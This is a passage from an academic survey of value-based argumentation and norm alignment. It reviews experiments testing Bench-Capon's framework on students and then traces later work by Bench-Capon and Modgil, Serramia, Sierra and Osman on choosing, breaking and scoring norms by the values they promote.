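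In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) set a stricter test. They asked whether differences in a single trait, people's dislike of inequality, could explain all the variation in play across three games in 15 societies. An explanation with one adjustable trait is much easier to refute than one with six weights. Atkinson and Bench-Capon themselves proposed a better test for future work, in which researchers would use a questionnaire to find out people's value preferences and then see whether those preferences predicted how they played.

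### What students made of the insulin debate

Bodanza and Freidin (2023) did something similar for arguments in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*. Other researchers had tested Dung's framework, which has no values, on people, but as far as Bodanza and Freidin knew, nobody had tested the value-based version. Cramer and Guillaume tried twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments and found that some participants used a simple strategy that matched Dung's sceptical procedure, while others used a more demanding one that fitted a different theory. Rosenfeld and Kraus found that a significant share of people accepted arguments that attacked each other, which Dung's definitions forbid but Bench-Capon's allow when the attack fails.

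Their first experiment used 64 undergraduates at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Bahía Blanca, mostly aged 18 to 20, with no background in logic. The students read the insulin story, with a woman called Martina in place of Hal, and four arguments that followed Bench-Capon's chain. Argument A was that Martina was justified in taking the insulin to save a life, and B was the objection that this infringes Carla's property. According to C, Martina could take the insulin if she replaced it after the emergency. According to D, she need not replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

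The students said which values each argument promoted, how they ranked life and property in this situation, which arguments defeated which, and which won the debate.

Most students agreed with Bench-Capon that A promotes life and B promotes property. He had also assigned C to property, but only one of the 64 students did the same, while 38 per cent linked C to life, 31 per cent to both values and 30 per cent to neither. Their answers are defensible, since C is also a reason to let Martina save herself. Every audience in Bench-Capon's framework accepts D, but only about 1 per cent of the students did.

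The most popular verdict, with 31 per cent, was that A and C won together, meaning that Martina may take the insulin but has to replace it. In Bench-Capon's framework, A and C are the effective arguments for an audience that puts property first. But none of the students who gave this verdict put property first. Sixty per cent put life first, and the rest ranked the two values equally. The original chain of arguments cannot express this combination of views with only two values.

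In the second experiment, 62 other students were asked whether the debate left out anything important. Nineteen wrote something, and eleven objected to D or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. Several pointed out that Carla might run short and be in danger herself. Bench-Capon had added the same argument to his own version in 2003, so the students were judging a fuller debate than the one on the questionnaire.

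### An objection that nothing answers

For their third experiment, Bodanza and Freidin wanted a case in which the direction of attack was clear. They gave 56 students two arguments. Argument A was that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible for the crime. Argument B, a reply to A, was that the evidence was obtained illegally, so it cannot be used to convict him.

B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so every audience in a value-based framework must accept B. If the audience ranks legality at least as high as evidence, B defeats A. If it ranks evidence higher, the attack fails and it accepts both. Most students read the case as intended, with 70 per cent saying that B attacked A and only 18 per cent that A attacked B. Yet 45 per cent chose A alone as the winner, while 27 per cent chose B alone. A further 14 per cent chose both, so only 41 per cent chose B at all.

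Bodanza and Freidin's rival hypothesis was that when an attack fails because the attacked argument has the preferred value, people reject the attacker. Amgoud and Vesic's reversal of failed attacks has the same effect. The test depends on 27 students who linked A with evidence and B with legality and did not rank legality higher. Six of them (22 per cent) answered as the framework predicts. Bodanza and Freidin count 23 (85 per cent) as supporting their own hypothesis, but that figure includes everyone who chose at most one argument, whichever it was. As they state it, the hypothesis predicts more specifically that students who prefer evidence will choose only A and students who rank the values equally will choose only B. Eight students in the first group and five in the second did so, or 13 of the 27 (48 per cent).

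The framework can also explain those eight students better than its score suggests. They were asked which argument they would accept as the *winner*. Someone who votes to convict may still think the police behaved badly and that this counts against a conviction. In terms Bench-Capon and colleagues introduced in 2007, this person accepts both arguments, but only A is effective. The students' answers don't show whether they thought the illegality had no force or just not enough, so they can't be used to choose between Bench-Capon's rule and reversal. The two rules give the same winner here and differ only over whether the losing objection survives.

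The nine students who ranked the values equally and still chose only A are harder to explain, because under Bench-Capon's rule an attack between equals succeeds. Bodanza and Freidin suggest that these students may have felt that the two arguments attacked each other, in which case either could win. The rule that a tie favours the attacker comes from Dung's framework, and Perelman's account of values doesn't require it.

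### How well did values predict the answers?

For each student in these three experiments, Bodanza and Freidin derived the framework's predictions from that student's own answers about values and conflicts. They compared these predictions with those of Dung's framework and those of a simple rule that ignores conflicts and accepts whichever arguments promote the preferred value. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Its last row gives the approximate score, counting each argument separately, for predicting that every student would agree with the majority on each argument.

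| Method | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based framework | 69.6 | 69.4 | 49.1 |
| Dung's framework | 66.4 | 68.5 | 44.6 |
| Preferred value only | 71.9 | 62.9 | 59.8 |
| Majority verdict for everyone | 75 | 74 | 59 |

In the first experiment, the difference between the framework and the simple rule was well within the margin of error. In the third, only the simple rule, of the three models, did better than chance. Bodanza and Freidin conclude that people mostly accept the arguments that promote the values they prefer, regardless of how the arguments interact.

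The second experiment does not fit that conclusion very well, because the framework did clearly better than the simple rule. Bodanza and Freidin think a change in the questionnaire may be responsible. The first group had compared life and property directly, while the second rated each on a scale from 1 to 10, and people's separate ratings don't always agree with their direct comparisons. The framework's lead is also little evidence that values help, since Dung's framework did almost as well without them. Both frameworks used the students' reports of which argument defeated which, and a student who reports that A defeats B has more or less said that A is winning.

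None of the models beat the majority verdict by more than a point, and they all did worse in the first two experiments. The majority verdict has an unfair advantage because it is calculated from the results themselves. Still, predictions tailored to each student's values ought to improve on one that treats all the students alike, and these did not.

### Several values in one argument

Bodanza and Freidin thought the limit of one value per argument was part of the problem. The first questionnaire had listed "right to life and right to property" as a single option, which may have attracted students who were unsure. The second let students tick each value separately, and 27 per cent still linked C to both.

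They propose two changes to the framework. In the multi-value version, an argument can promote any number of values, and an attack fails only if the attacked argument promotes some value that the audience prefers to *every* value of the attacker. In the quantitative version, each argument has a strength:

$$strength(X) = \sum_{v \in V} v(X) \times importance(v)$$

Here $v(X)$ is the degree to which argument $X$ promotes value $v$, and $importance(v)$ is the weight the audience gives to that value. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument is stronger than the attacking one.

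*Young v Hitchens* shows the difference. The plaintiff's argument promotes productivity, while the defendant's promotes both productivity and less litigation. If the audience ranks productivity higher, neither argument in the multi-value version promotes a value that the audience prefers to everything on the other side, so both attacks succeed and the defendant's extra reason still has no effect. In the quantitative version, if productivity has a weight of 8 and less litigation a weight of 3, and each argument fully promotes its values, the plaintiff's argument has a strength of 8 and the defendant's 11. The defendant wins, as he should. The drawbacks are that somebody has to supply the numbers and that many minor values can now outweigh a major one.

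The experiments give these changes only weak support. Both versions predicted 67.7 per cent of the answers in the second experiment, slightly less than the original framework. However, Bodanza and Freidin tested the original only on the 45 students who gave each argument at most one value, so the comparison is not quite even. The simple rule improved from 62.9 to 65.3 per cent when it added up importance ratings instead of using a ranking, but the margins of error overlap. The students expressed degrees of importance, but the questionnaire had asked them for a number from 1 to 10. There is better evidence that people see several values in one argument than that they add them up.

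### Convict or acquit

The fourth experiment tested whether the conclusion of a debate affects how people judge it. Seventy-four students read two versions of a criminal case, each with three arguments:

- A: X should be acquitted, because one piece of evidence shows he was not responsible.
- B: That evidence, together with a second piece, clearly shows that he was responsible.
- C: The second piece was obtained illegally, so it cannot be used to convict him.

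The other version swapped guilt and innocence throughout, so that A called for a conviction and C excluded evidence that would have cleared X. Both versions had the same structure of arguments, attacks and values. Thirty-five students read the acquittal version first, and 39 the conviction version.

If framing had no effect, a student who chose B in one version should have chosen B in the other. Between 57 and 59 per cent of the students were consistent in this sense. Overall support for each argument hardly changed between versions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Fifteen students, about a fifth, changed how they ranked evidence against legality. They tended to give more weight to whichever value helped the accused. This is consistent with a bias towards leniency, but 15 people are too few to establish one.

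This effect, if real, differs from the one in the Dictator Game model. In that model the wording brings different arguments to mind, whereas the students had equivalent arguments in front of them and some changed their ranking of the values. A value ordering that changes with who benefits from it is not much use for predicting the next case.

The framework again made poor predictions. C has no attacker, so the framework predicts that every audience will accept it, but 66 per cent of the students who preferred evidence to legality did not. No student chose exactly the predicted set of arguments in both versions, partly because the framework always predicts two winners here and the totals show that most students named only one. When Bodanza and Freidin counted any argument from the predicted set as a success, the framework was correct about 35 per cent of the time. The rule based only on the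 preferred value was correct about 77 per cent of the time in one group and 64 per cent in the other.

### Describing people or advising them

All four groups of participants were students from one Argentine city, and they judged variations on only two stories. The wording of the questions also caused trouble. Bodanza and Freidin thought that the Spanish word *ataque* could have connotations, such as ones about a speaker's intentions, that non-specialists would find hard to perceive. The first two questionnaires therefore asked which arguments were incompatible. The third asked whether B "is used to attack" A, and a reviewer objected that this concerns what a speaker does with an argument, whereas an attack in the model holds whether or not anyone uses it. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with other people or stories.

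Even after a large and careful replication, Bench-Capon could reply that a value-based framework may describe how an ideal audience would reason if it could set aside its biases and any unstated arguments. Bodanza and Freidin accept this reply. People make mistakes in arithmetic too, and nobody revises arithmetic to fit them. On this view, the student who convicts X and sees no force in the objection about illegal evidence has made an error. The model could help her see that she has outweighed the objection without answering it.

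The comparison with arithmetic is limited. Proofs support arithmetic, but researchers justify rules for accepting arguments largely by intuitions about a handful of examples, as Bodanza and Freidin point out. If most people don't share an intuition, that is some evidence against any rule that depends on it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also make a partly descriptive claim when they write that their models capture concepts "reflected in everyday human reasoning".

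The reply also doesn't cover the information that a designer puts into the framework. The students who thought that C promoted life made no error of reasoning. A program that used Bench-Capon's label for C would misrepresent their views even if its rules were perfect and it had their exact ranking of life and property. Somebody has to ask people which values they think each argument promotes before advising them on what follows from their values.

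Persuasion, the framework's original subject, requires a description of real audiences, as Perelman insisted. An advocate relying on Bench-Capon's definitions would expect an unanswered objection about illegal evidence to carry some weight with any jury. An argument from the evidence would probably have worked better with these students.

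## From ranked values to degrees of norm alignment, 2015 to 2021

Researchers used value-based frameworks to evaluate arguments, and the transition systems that grew out of them to evaluate actions. From 2015, researchers began to evaluate norms in similar terms. Bench-Capon and Modgil wanted agents that could decide when to break a norm. Marc Serramia, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and others in Barcelona wanted to help a public authority choose which norms to adopt. Carles Sierra and colleagues, at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, wanted to measure how well a norm serves a value. Their measure gives a number between −1 and 1 and doesn't involve arguments.

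### When an agent should break a norm

Designers of multiagent systems usually enforce norms either by making the forbidden action impossible or by writing the norm as a rule and often punishing agents that break it. Bench-Capon and Modgil objected to both methods in *When and How to Violate Norms* (2016). Suppose a town tries to keep visitors to Hart's park safe by putting bollards at the entrance to keep vehicles out. Its engineers can prove that no vehicle will get in, but if a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards endanger that visitor by blocking the ambulance.

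A fine would at least leave the ambulance driver a choice, but also a reason to stay outside. In 2015 Bench-Capon had distinguished fines that work as a charge, like those in a library, from fines meant to deter. A deterrent fine causes trouble whenever breaking the rule is right. The authority can waive the penalty, but only if it agrees that the violation was justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite Gandhi and Mandela as people who could not count on such agreement.

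They take their view of rules from the philosopher R. M. Hare. On this view, people think hard about a moral problem once and then store the answer as a simple rule, so they needn't repeat the work. The rule is good enough for ordinary cases, but in an unusual one an agent has to go back to the values the rule was meant to serve.

*Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) gave a fuller account of how an agent could do this. The agent reasons from a value-labelled transition system, as in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2007 method. It doesn't consider the norm in this reasoning, so it can find that breaking the norm would better serve its values.

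Their example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves both safety and progress. A driver comes up to a stationary obstacle while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions. In 15 of them the first driver keeps to the rule. Ten of those end with the car hitting the obstacle, and in the other five the driver stops and makes no progress. Changing lane leads to a head-on collision if the other car continues or slows down. If the other car stops, everybody is safe and its driver only loses time. Mounting the pavement puts pedestrians at risk.

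If no car is coming, changing lane gets the driver past the obstacle with no risk to anyone, whereas obeying the rule means staying put. Based on the values, the driver should therefore break the rule, and do so by changing lane rather than by driving on the pavement, which would be another way past.

Traffic law in practice allows drivers to pull out around an obstacle, but Bench-Capon and Modgil count any departure from the main rule as a violation, because no list of exceptions can cover every case. The problem is harder when another car is approaching, because the driver needs to know how likely it is to stop, and plus and minus signs don't show this. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the driver can either argue about what the other driver will do or calculate an expected value, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon did for economic games.

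So numbers had a limited place even here. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Bench-Capon and Modgil reject replacing values entirely with utilities, because agents would have to apply a "view from the angels" calculus to moral decisions. The 2017 article says that degrees of promotion might be desirable and mentions that Sartor had argued for them, but leaves them to future work because researchers did not yet agree on the best approach.

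### Why a society has the norms it has

Values can also explain why a norm exists. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, which they model as a transition system. The ant works all summer and stores food while the grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves. The same transition system fits the parable of the prodigal son, in which the father takes the penitent son back and feeds him.

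If life and pleasure are the only values, an agent has a good argument for working in summer, because playing puts its life at risk. This supports a norm against playing. But agents will be tempted to play and then beg for food. Simulations by Mahmoud and colleagues, including Bench-Capon, had found that norms collapse unless agents punish violators and those who fail to punish them. The society therefore needs a second norm that forbids giving food to those who played.

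The second norm is harder to justify. An ant that refuses food seems to selfishly put its own pleasure above another's life. Bench-Capon and Modgil respond by adding the value of justice and ranking it above the grasshopper's life. For the parable, they add mercy and rank it above justice. They also suggest a compromise, in which an agent must meet the first request for food but need not meet later ones.

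These additions make sense of both stories, but they also show how freely people can supply a value once they know which norm they want to defend. The fishermen in *Young v Hitchens* could choose their preferences just as freely. The later ranking for a society with money is, from highest to lowest, life, honesty, culture, generosity, deference, justice, pleasure and frivolity. Taken literally, it requires the ant to feed the grasshopper after all, because life now outranks justice.

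*Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, a shorter 2016 paper by Bench-Capon, describes norms as corresponding to particular value orderings, and so encouraging them. An agent that breaks norms responsibly needs an ordering that its society would accept. Bench-Capon and Modgil propose to find one in court decisions and moral tales. They decline to use machine learning because it finds rules that fit most cases, and they are interested in the exceptions. They also say that fables and parables leave little doubt about the intended preference. That may be true of each story separately, but their two examples support opposite answers to a request for food, and a designer still has to decide whether the son's repentance in one of them accounts for the difference.

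### Choosing norms by the values they promote

Serramia and colleagues took the position of a regulator who wants to pick a good set of norms from a long list of candidates. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, had already treated this as an optimisation problem. Two norms may be incompatible or interchangeable, or one may be a more general version of the other. An acceptable set contains no incompatible or redundant norms, and the regulator looks for the acceptable set that represents the most candidates at the lowest cost.

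Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, worked out how to include values. The regulator supplies two things: a ranking of the values, which may be incomplete, and a table that rates each norm's support for each value from −1 (totally demotes it) to 1 (totally promotes it). The method turns the ranking into weights. The weight of a value $v$ is a random number $\varepsilon_v$ between 0 and 1, plus the weights of the values ranked immediately below it:

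$$u(v) = \varepsilon_v + \sum_{w\ \text{just below}\ v} u(w)$$

The support that a set of norms $\Omega$ gives to the society's values is then a weighted sum:

$$support(\Omega) = \sum_{n \in \Omega} \sum_{v \in V} val(n, v) \times u(v)$$

A standard optimisation program finds the best acceptable set of norms, balancing this support against cost and representation. In tests it handled 1,000 norms in about seven seconds and 5,000 in under four minutes. Serramia and colleagues suggest using it for consultations such as Parlement et Citoyens, a French website where citizens had proposed 1,411 articles of law by November 2017.

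The random numbers prevent ties, but they also determine which of two values weighs more when the regulator has not compared them. Running the program twice could therefore produce different sets of laws, which a government might find hard to explain to the people who must obey them.

Their example concerns border control at an airport. One norm lets all passengers cross freely. The others require passengers to register their passports or fill in a form, and the form rule has separate versions for everyone, for locals and for visitors. Free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other norms do the reverse. If the society prefers free movement to safety and every random number is 1, free movement has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Free crossing then scores 2 − 1 = 1, and each of the other norms scores 1 − 2 = −1.

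Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions: free crossing plus the form for locals, and free crossing plus the form for visitors. By their own scores, adding either form reduces the total from 1 to 0, so free crossing alone has more support. The published answer is correct only if one ignores the form's harm to free movement.

A conflict between norms resembles an attack in Dung's framework, and Serramia and colleagues also call a set without conflicts "conflict-free". But an audience cannot override such a conflict by preferring one value to another. Free crossing and compulsory passport checks are incompatible however much anyone values safety, and the values only affect which one the regulator keeps. Unlike arguments in Dung's framework, norms also do not defend one another.

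### A sum that overrules the ranking

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) criticised the 2018 method in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. The method was supposed to prefer norms that serve more important values, but many norms serving a less important value could outweigh one serving a more important value.

A longer list of airport norms illustrates this. Free crossing promotes free movement, and six different checks promote safety. If free movement has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, free crossing scores 2, while a passport check, a security check and a customs form together score 3. The method therefore selects the checks, even though the society said it preferred free movement.

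The demonstration counts only what norms promote, not what they demote. With the full demotions from the 2018 example, each check would score −1 and free crossing would win. The criticism still holds, because the problem returns when the demotions are milder. If each check demotes free movement by only 0.2, it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Three checks then score 1.8, while free crossing, which still fully demotes safety, scores 1.

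The 2020 method compares sets of norms by their most preferred norms and uses less preferred ones only to break ties. Serramia and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can reproduce this comparison exactly if the weights are large enough. In the airport example, free crossing gets a weight of 7 because the six safety norms have a combined weight of 6. Chorley and Bench-Capon's weights for the trade secret cases had the same property.

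To get this result, Serramia and colleagues gave up the ratings from −1 to 1. Instead, a norm either promotes a value or does not, and they left demotion to future work. They argued that regulators find degrees of promotion hard to establish and that turning qualitative judgements into numbers risks introducing errors and bias. This moved back towards Bench-Capon's original position, for practical reasons.

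The new method still counts norms. If the society values free movement and safety equally, the program chooses three checks over free crossing because three is more than one. A regulator who wanted more checks could split one of them into several smaller rules, which would raise the count even though passengers would go through the same procedure.

### Measuring alignment along a path

Neither method explains where the table of norms and values comes from. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) object that the 2018 method doesn't define what a value is and assumes that somebody already knows how much each norm supports each value. They set out to calculate that support with their own approach, which they first presented at a workshop in 2019.

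They describe the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A value is a preference between states, as it was for van der Weide and Dignum, but this preference also has a size:

$$Prf^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s') \in [-1, 1]$$

This is how much agent $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ with respect to value $v$. A positive number means that $s'$ is better, a negative number that it is worse, and zero that the agent is indifferent. The preference should depend on facts about the two states that are relevant to the value. For equality between women and men, these include whether they receive the same pay and equal parental leave.

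A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has the whole salary. Under a 20 per cent income tax, the same action leads to a state in which the worker has 80 per cent of it. To judge the tax, one follows the paths that are possible once it is in force and averages the agent's preferences over all their steps:

$$Algn^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{p \in paths}\ \sum_{d=1}^{length(p)} Prf^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{\displaystyle\sum_{p \in paths} length(p)}$$

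Here $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after step $d$ of path $p$. Suppose a norm allows two paths. One has two steps, with preferences of +0.4 and −0.1, and the other has one step, with a preference of +0.3. The norm's degree of alignment with the value is (0.4 − 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues take a random sample of paths of a fixed length.

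A norm's alignment score alone does not show what difference the norm makes. In a country that is becoming more equal anyway, an unrelated rule about bicycle bells would score well on equality. Sierra and colleagues therefore also define *relative alignment*, the difference between the scores of two norms, one of which can be the absence of any rule.

An average can also hide a very bad step, since a hundred steps that each improve matters by 0.01 cancel out one that is as bad as the scale allows. The formula treats every step as equally likely, although people choose some actions more often than others and norms exist partly to change which ones they choose. Sierra and colleagues call the formula an initial proposal and suggest giving more weight to likelier or more distant steps, and considering how much the preferences fluctuate as well as their average.

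### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

In their example, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with three possible tax rules. The table shows what the players keep from each round.

| | No tax | Incremental tax | Tax of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 9 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

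The value is equality, and Sierra and colleagues give four versions of it. In the purest version, a state is better when the gap between the players' total gains is a smaller share of the larger total. They simulated 20,000 games for each combination of tax, version and playing style. When one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the incremental tax was the best aligned with pure equality, and the other two rules tied. When both players chose at random, no rule was better aligned than the others.

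The tie occurs because taking a third from both players leaves the gap the same share of the larger total. The incremental tax reduces the average gap from about 75 per cent to about 57 per cent if one player always defects, but only from 60 to about 57 per cent if one player always cooperates. In the latter case it also takes about half of each player's income, and nobody in the model receives the money. Someone who cared about prosperity would need to add it as another value.

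The players also ignore the tax when they choose their moves. Sierra and colleagues assume that norms influence behaviour through incentives, but they let the players act at random because strategy was not their subject. Under the incremental tax, which scores best on equality, mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection, so players who did respond to incentives would lose their main reason to cooperate.

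The other versions of equality give more weight to a player's own gain, and the last ignores equality. One of them is meant to favor higher personal gain only if equality does not fall. Its formula is half of the player's own proportional gain minus half of the other player's. If both players have 10 and the first rises to 20 while the second stays at 10, the formula gives the first player a preference of +0.25, even though equality has fallen. It is quite easy to write a function that does not express the intended value, and the score does not reveal the mistake.

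These four functions provide a way to measure the disagreement that interested van der Weide, in which people share a value but interpret it differently. A norm may align better with one person's interpretation of equality than with another's.

### Two judgements on speed cameras

An example shows the difference between ranking values and adding up degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installing speed cameras raises life by 0.2 and lowers freedom by 0.6, and that doing nothing changes neither value. Installing cameras produces its result in one step, so these changes are also the degrees of alignment.

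In a value-based framework, a government that ranks life above freedom installs the cameras. Sierra and colleagues leave open how to combine several values, but the simplest method they mention is a plain average. Here the average is (0.2 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.2, so the government does not install the cameras.

One could object that the average ignores the greater importance of life. Weights of 0.8 for life and 0.2 for freedom give 0.16 − 0.12 = +0.04, which favors the cameras. But if the cameras reduce freedom by 0.9 rather than 0.6, the total becomes 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02 and the decision changes.

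| Method | Freedom falls by 0.6 | Freedom falls by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Life ranked above freedom | Cameras | Cameras |
| Plain average | No cameras (−0.2) | No cameras (−0.35) |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Cameras (+0.04) | No cameras (−0.02) |

A strict ranking gives the same result however much freedom people lose and however few lives the cameras save. With these particular numbers, some weights also do this. Once life has more than five sixths of the total weight, a gain of 0.2 in life outweighs even the complete loss of freedom, which counts as −1. But a smaller gain would require a larger weight on life, so no fixed pair of weights matches the ranking for every possible gain unless freedom has zero weight. Serramia and colleagues could find exact weights in 2020 because they were counting a finite list of norms, and a norm could not promote a value only slightly.

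Most people would probably want their government to consider how many lives the cameras save and how much they intrude, and the weighted sum does that. But the model does not define how large a loss of freedom a fall of 0.6 represents. A judge who scored the same intrusion as a fall of 0.1 would get a plain average of +0.05 and install the cameras. Their scores would differ in the same way whether the two judges disagreed about how bad the intrusion is or about how to use the scale. A ranking does not depend on the scale, provided that the judges agree on which values rise and which fall.

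The two methods also treat uncertainty differently. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, the government settles on a prediction of what motorists will do before it applies its ranking of values. Sierra and colleagues' formula would average over all possible results of installing cameras, weighting each equally. If realistic probabilities replaced the equal weights, a small chance of saving lives would count for less than a large one.

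### What carried over and what changed

Sierra and colleagues kept the idea that a step from one state to another can promote or demote a value. They also kept the evaluation relative to someone's preferences, so a norm has no degree of alignment until one specifies whose preferences count. The agent $\alpha$ in their formula plays part of the role of Bench-Capon's audience.

An audience, however, ranks values against each other, whereas agent $\alpha$ compares states under one value at a time. Sierra and colleagues say informally that societies and individuals order their values by importance, but their definitions never use this order. It could only enter through the function that combines the values, which they leave to future work.

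Replacing signs with degrees makes it possible to add values together. Sierra and colleagues accept in a footnote that judging by consequences "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that share a common measure, but add that nobody has to accept any particular way of combining them. Perelman had rejected such a common measure, and the 2003 framework did not use one.

The judgement now concerns a norm and everything that may happen under it. This suits a legislator, who has to consider thousands of journeys past a speed camera. But an agent facing an obstacle in the road has to decide what to do in its current state, and a norm that is well aligned on average over all paths can still be the wrong one to follow there. Bench-Capon and Modgil's method is more useful for that decision.

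Finally, norm alignment does not represent attacks or reasons. A value-based framework that accepts the argument for cameras still keeps the objection from freedom, whereas a total of +0.04 includes the loss of freedom only as a subtraction. The separate scores for life and freedom are available, but a critic who thinks the −0.6 is wrong has no critical questions with which to challenge it. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge this difference, describing Atkinson and Bench-Capon's labelled transitions as similar to their own but designed to let agents reason explicitly about plans, goals and the promotion of values.

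### How direct the descent was

The case for direct descent is strongest for Serramia and colleagues. In 2018 they said that they had adapted definitions from Bench-Capon and Atkinson's 2009 chapter and that Bench-Capon's 2016 work on norms had inspired their support ratings. Their co-author Michael Wooldridge had helped to create the transition systems that Atkinson and Bench-Capon later labelled with values.

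Even here, Serramia and colleagues drew only partly on Bench-Capon. Their method for selecting norms came from their own earlier research. The numbers may not have come from Bench-Capon either, although the 2020 paper credits him. The short version of his 2016 paper has only orderings, and the 2017 article, which consolidates that work, still leaves degrees of promotion to future work. Scores from −1 to 1 had appeared in Atkinson and colleagues' medical example of 2006, but Serramia and colleagues do not cite it for this purpose. They also wrote in 2018 that, as far as they knew, nobody else had considered the values that norms support, which is odd because Bench-Capon's paper is about exactly that.

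The evidence of influence is weaker for Sierra and colleagues. They cite Bench-Capon's 2003 article, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's revised scheme, van der Weide's work and the 2017 article on breaking norms, and they call value-based argumentation "close" to their main assumptions. But they write this in a survey of related work, and they credit the assumptions themselves to other fields. Their idea of a value comes largely from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who studied people's values across many countries and treated values as standards that go beyond particular actions. Their view of norms comes from research on normative multiagent systems, and their way of judging actions comes from consequentialism. Both groups could have adopted the labelled transition system independently, since it is a standard tool in computer science.

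Value-based argumentation was therefore a precursor in the sense that it came first and contained some of the same ideas, but Sierra and colleagues did not begin with Bench-Capon's framework and replace its rankings with numbers. The most specific link between the two is the work of Serramia and colleagues, two of whom worked at the same institute as Sierra. They had taken the promotion of values from Bench-Capon and applied it to norms, but had left the degrees of promotion for somebody else to supply. Sierra and colleagues point out this gap when explaining how their own work differs.

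## Value-aware agents and the return of argumentation, 2022 to 2026

A norm can score well on equality even if the agents in the society have no notion of equality. Nardine Osman, who worked with Sierra on the alignment score, later set a more demanding target. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines value-aware AI as a system that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. A value system is a set of values and some account of how much each one matters.

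Bench-Capon's 2003 framework offers little help with identifying values because it takes the ranking as given, although the procedure that he and his colleagues added in 2007 can work out a ranking from the arguments a person accepts. The framework doesn't help with understanding values. In the insulin debate, "life" and "property" are only names, and the verdicts would be the same if Bench-Capon had called them "red" and "blue".

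Value-based argumentation does better at helping an agent abide by a value system. Given a complete ranking of the values, it identifies the effective arguments, which determine what the agent should do. It needs a set of arguments to start from, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition systems can generate.

The framework is best at explanation. It can trace the disagreement over whether Hal should pay to different rankings of life and property, so it can also explain the behaviour of others.

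### Were values only labels?

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier researchers for treating values as "inert labels", which programmers attached to options or plans but agents did not reason with. It does not mention Bench-Capon, and the only work on argumentation it criticises is a 2018 paper by Liao, Anderson and Anderson.

The values in the 2003 framework can fairly be called "labels", because the framework assigns one to each argument without saying why. Almost none of Bodanza and Freidin's students agreed with Bench-Capon's label for Carla's compensation, and nobody can dispute that label within the model. But the labels affect the reasoning by determining which attacks succeed, so they are not "inert".

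By 2016 argumentation researchers had largely answered the complaint about labels. Atkinson and colleagues' critical questions let an opponent deny that a goal promotes a value. Van der Weide replaced the label with an ordering of states, Verheij let people dispute the link between an outcome and a value, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon's revised scheme derived each plus sign from rules. Montes and colleagues discuss none of this work.

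Labelling transitions with values remained convenient, however. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022), an agent ranks safety above good conditions and good conditions above privacy, and a function labels transitions as promoting or demoting these values, much as in 2007. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) attaches values to propositions instead. Each agent has a value profile that determines how it regards a given fact, and it acts to reach states that fit the profile better. Unlike a label on a transition, the profile shows which fact about the new state promotes or demotes a value.

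### Turning values into goals

Montes and colleagues call an agent value-aware if it explicitly represents what its values mean in practice. Following Schwartz, who held that each value expresses a type of goal, they leave the value abstract and program the goal. For example, gender equality becomes equal pay and career advancement for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of housework at home.

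An agent can satisfy these goals to different degrees, and the importance of a value sets the threshold for how much is enough. For economic equality, the agent could calculate the Gini index, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly everything. At an index of 0.35, an agent that cares deeply about equality might act, while one that tolerates anything below 0.45 would not.

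A threshold can therefore represent having enough of something, which a ranking cannot. But if two goals are below their thresholds and the agent can advance only one, the thresholds don't determine which one it should choose.

A longer, undated position paper, also called *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, describes how the agents use their goals to judge norms. Each agent models life under a proposed norm as a game, predicts how everyone will play, and works out how far the result would satisfy each of its goals. It then compares these degrees of satisfaction with its priorities. The more closely they match, the better aligned the norm is.

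This comparison penalises a norm for satisfying a goal to a higher degree than the goal's priority. Suppose an agent gives safety a priority of 0.9 and comfort 0.3. A norm that satisfies the two goals to exactly those degrees is a perfect match. A norm that achieves 0.9 on both would count as less aligned, even though it is just as good for safety and much better for comfort. Penalising only shortfalls would avoid this problem.

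The agents then negotiate over which norms to adopt, and the result will seldom be ideal for any of them. The position paper describes a hypothetical "socially equivalent agent" for whom the agreed norms would be ideal, and treats its values as those of the community. More than one set of values may fit the same norms, as with the rankings that Bench-Capon and Sartor inferred from precedents, and the position paper does not settle whether such an agent would exist or be unique.

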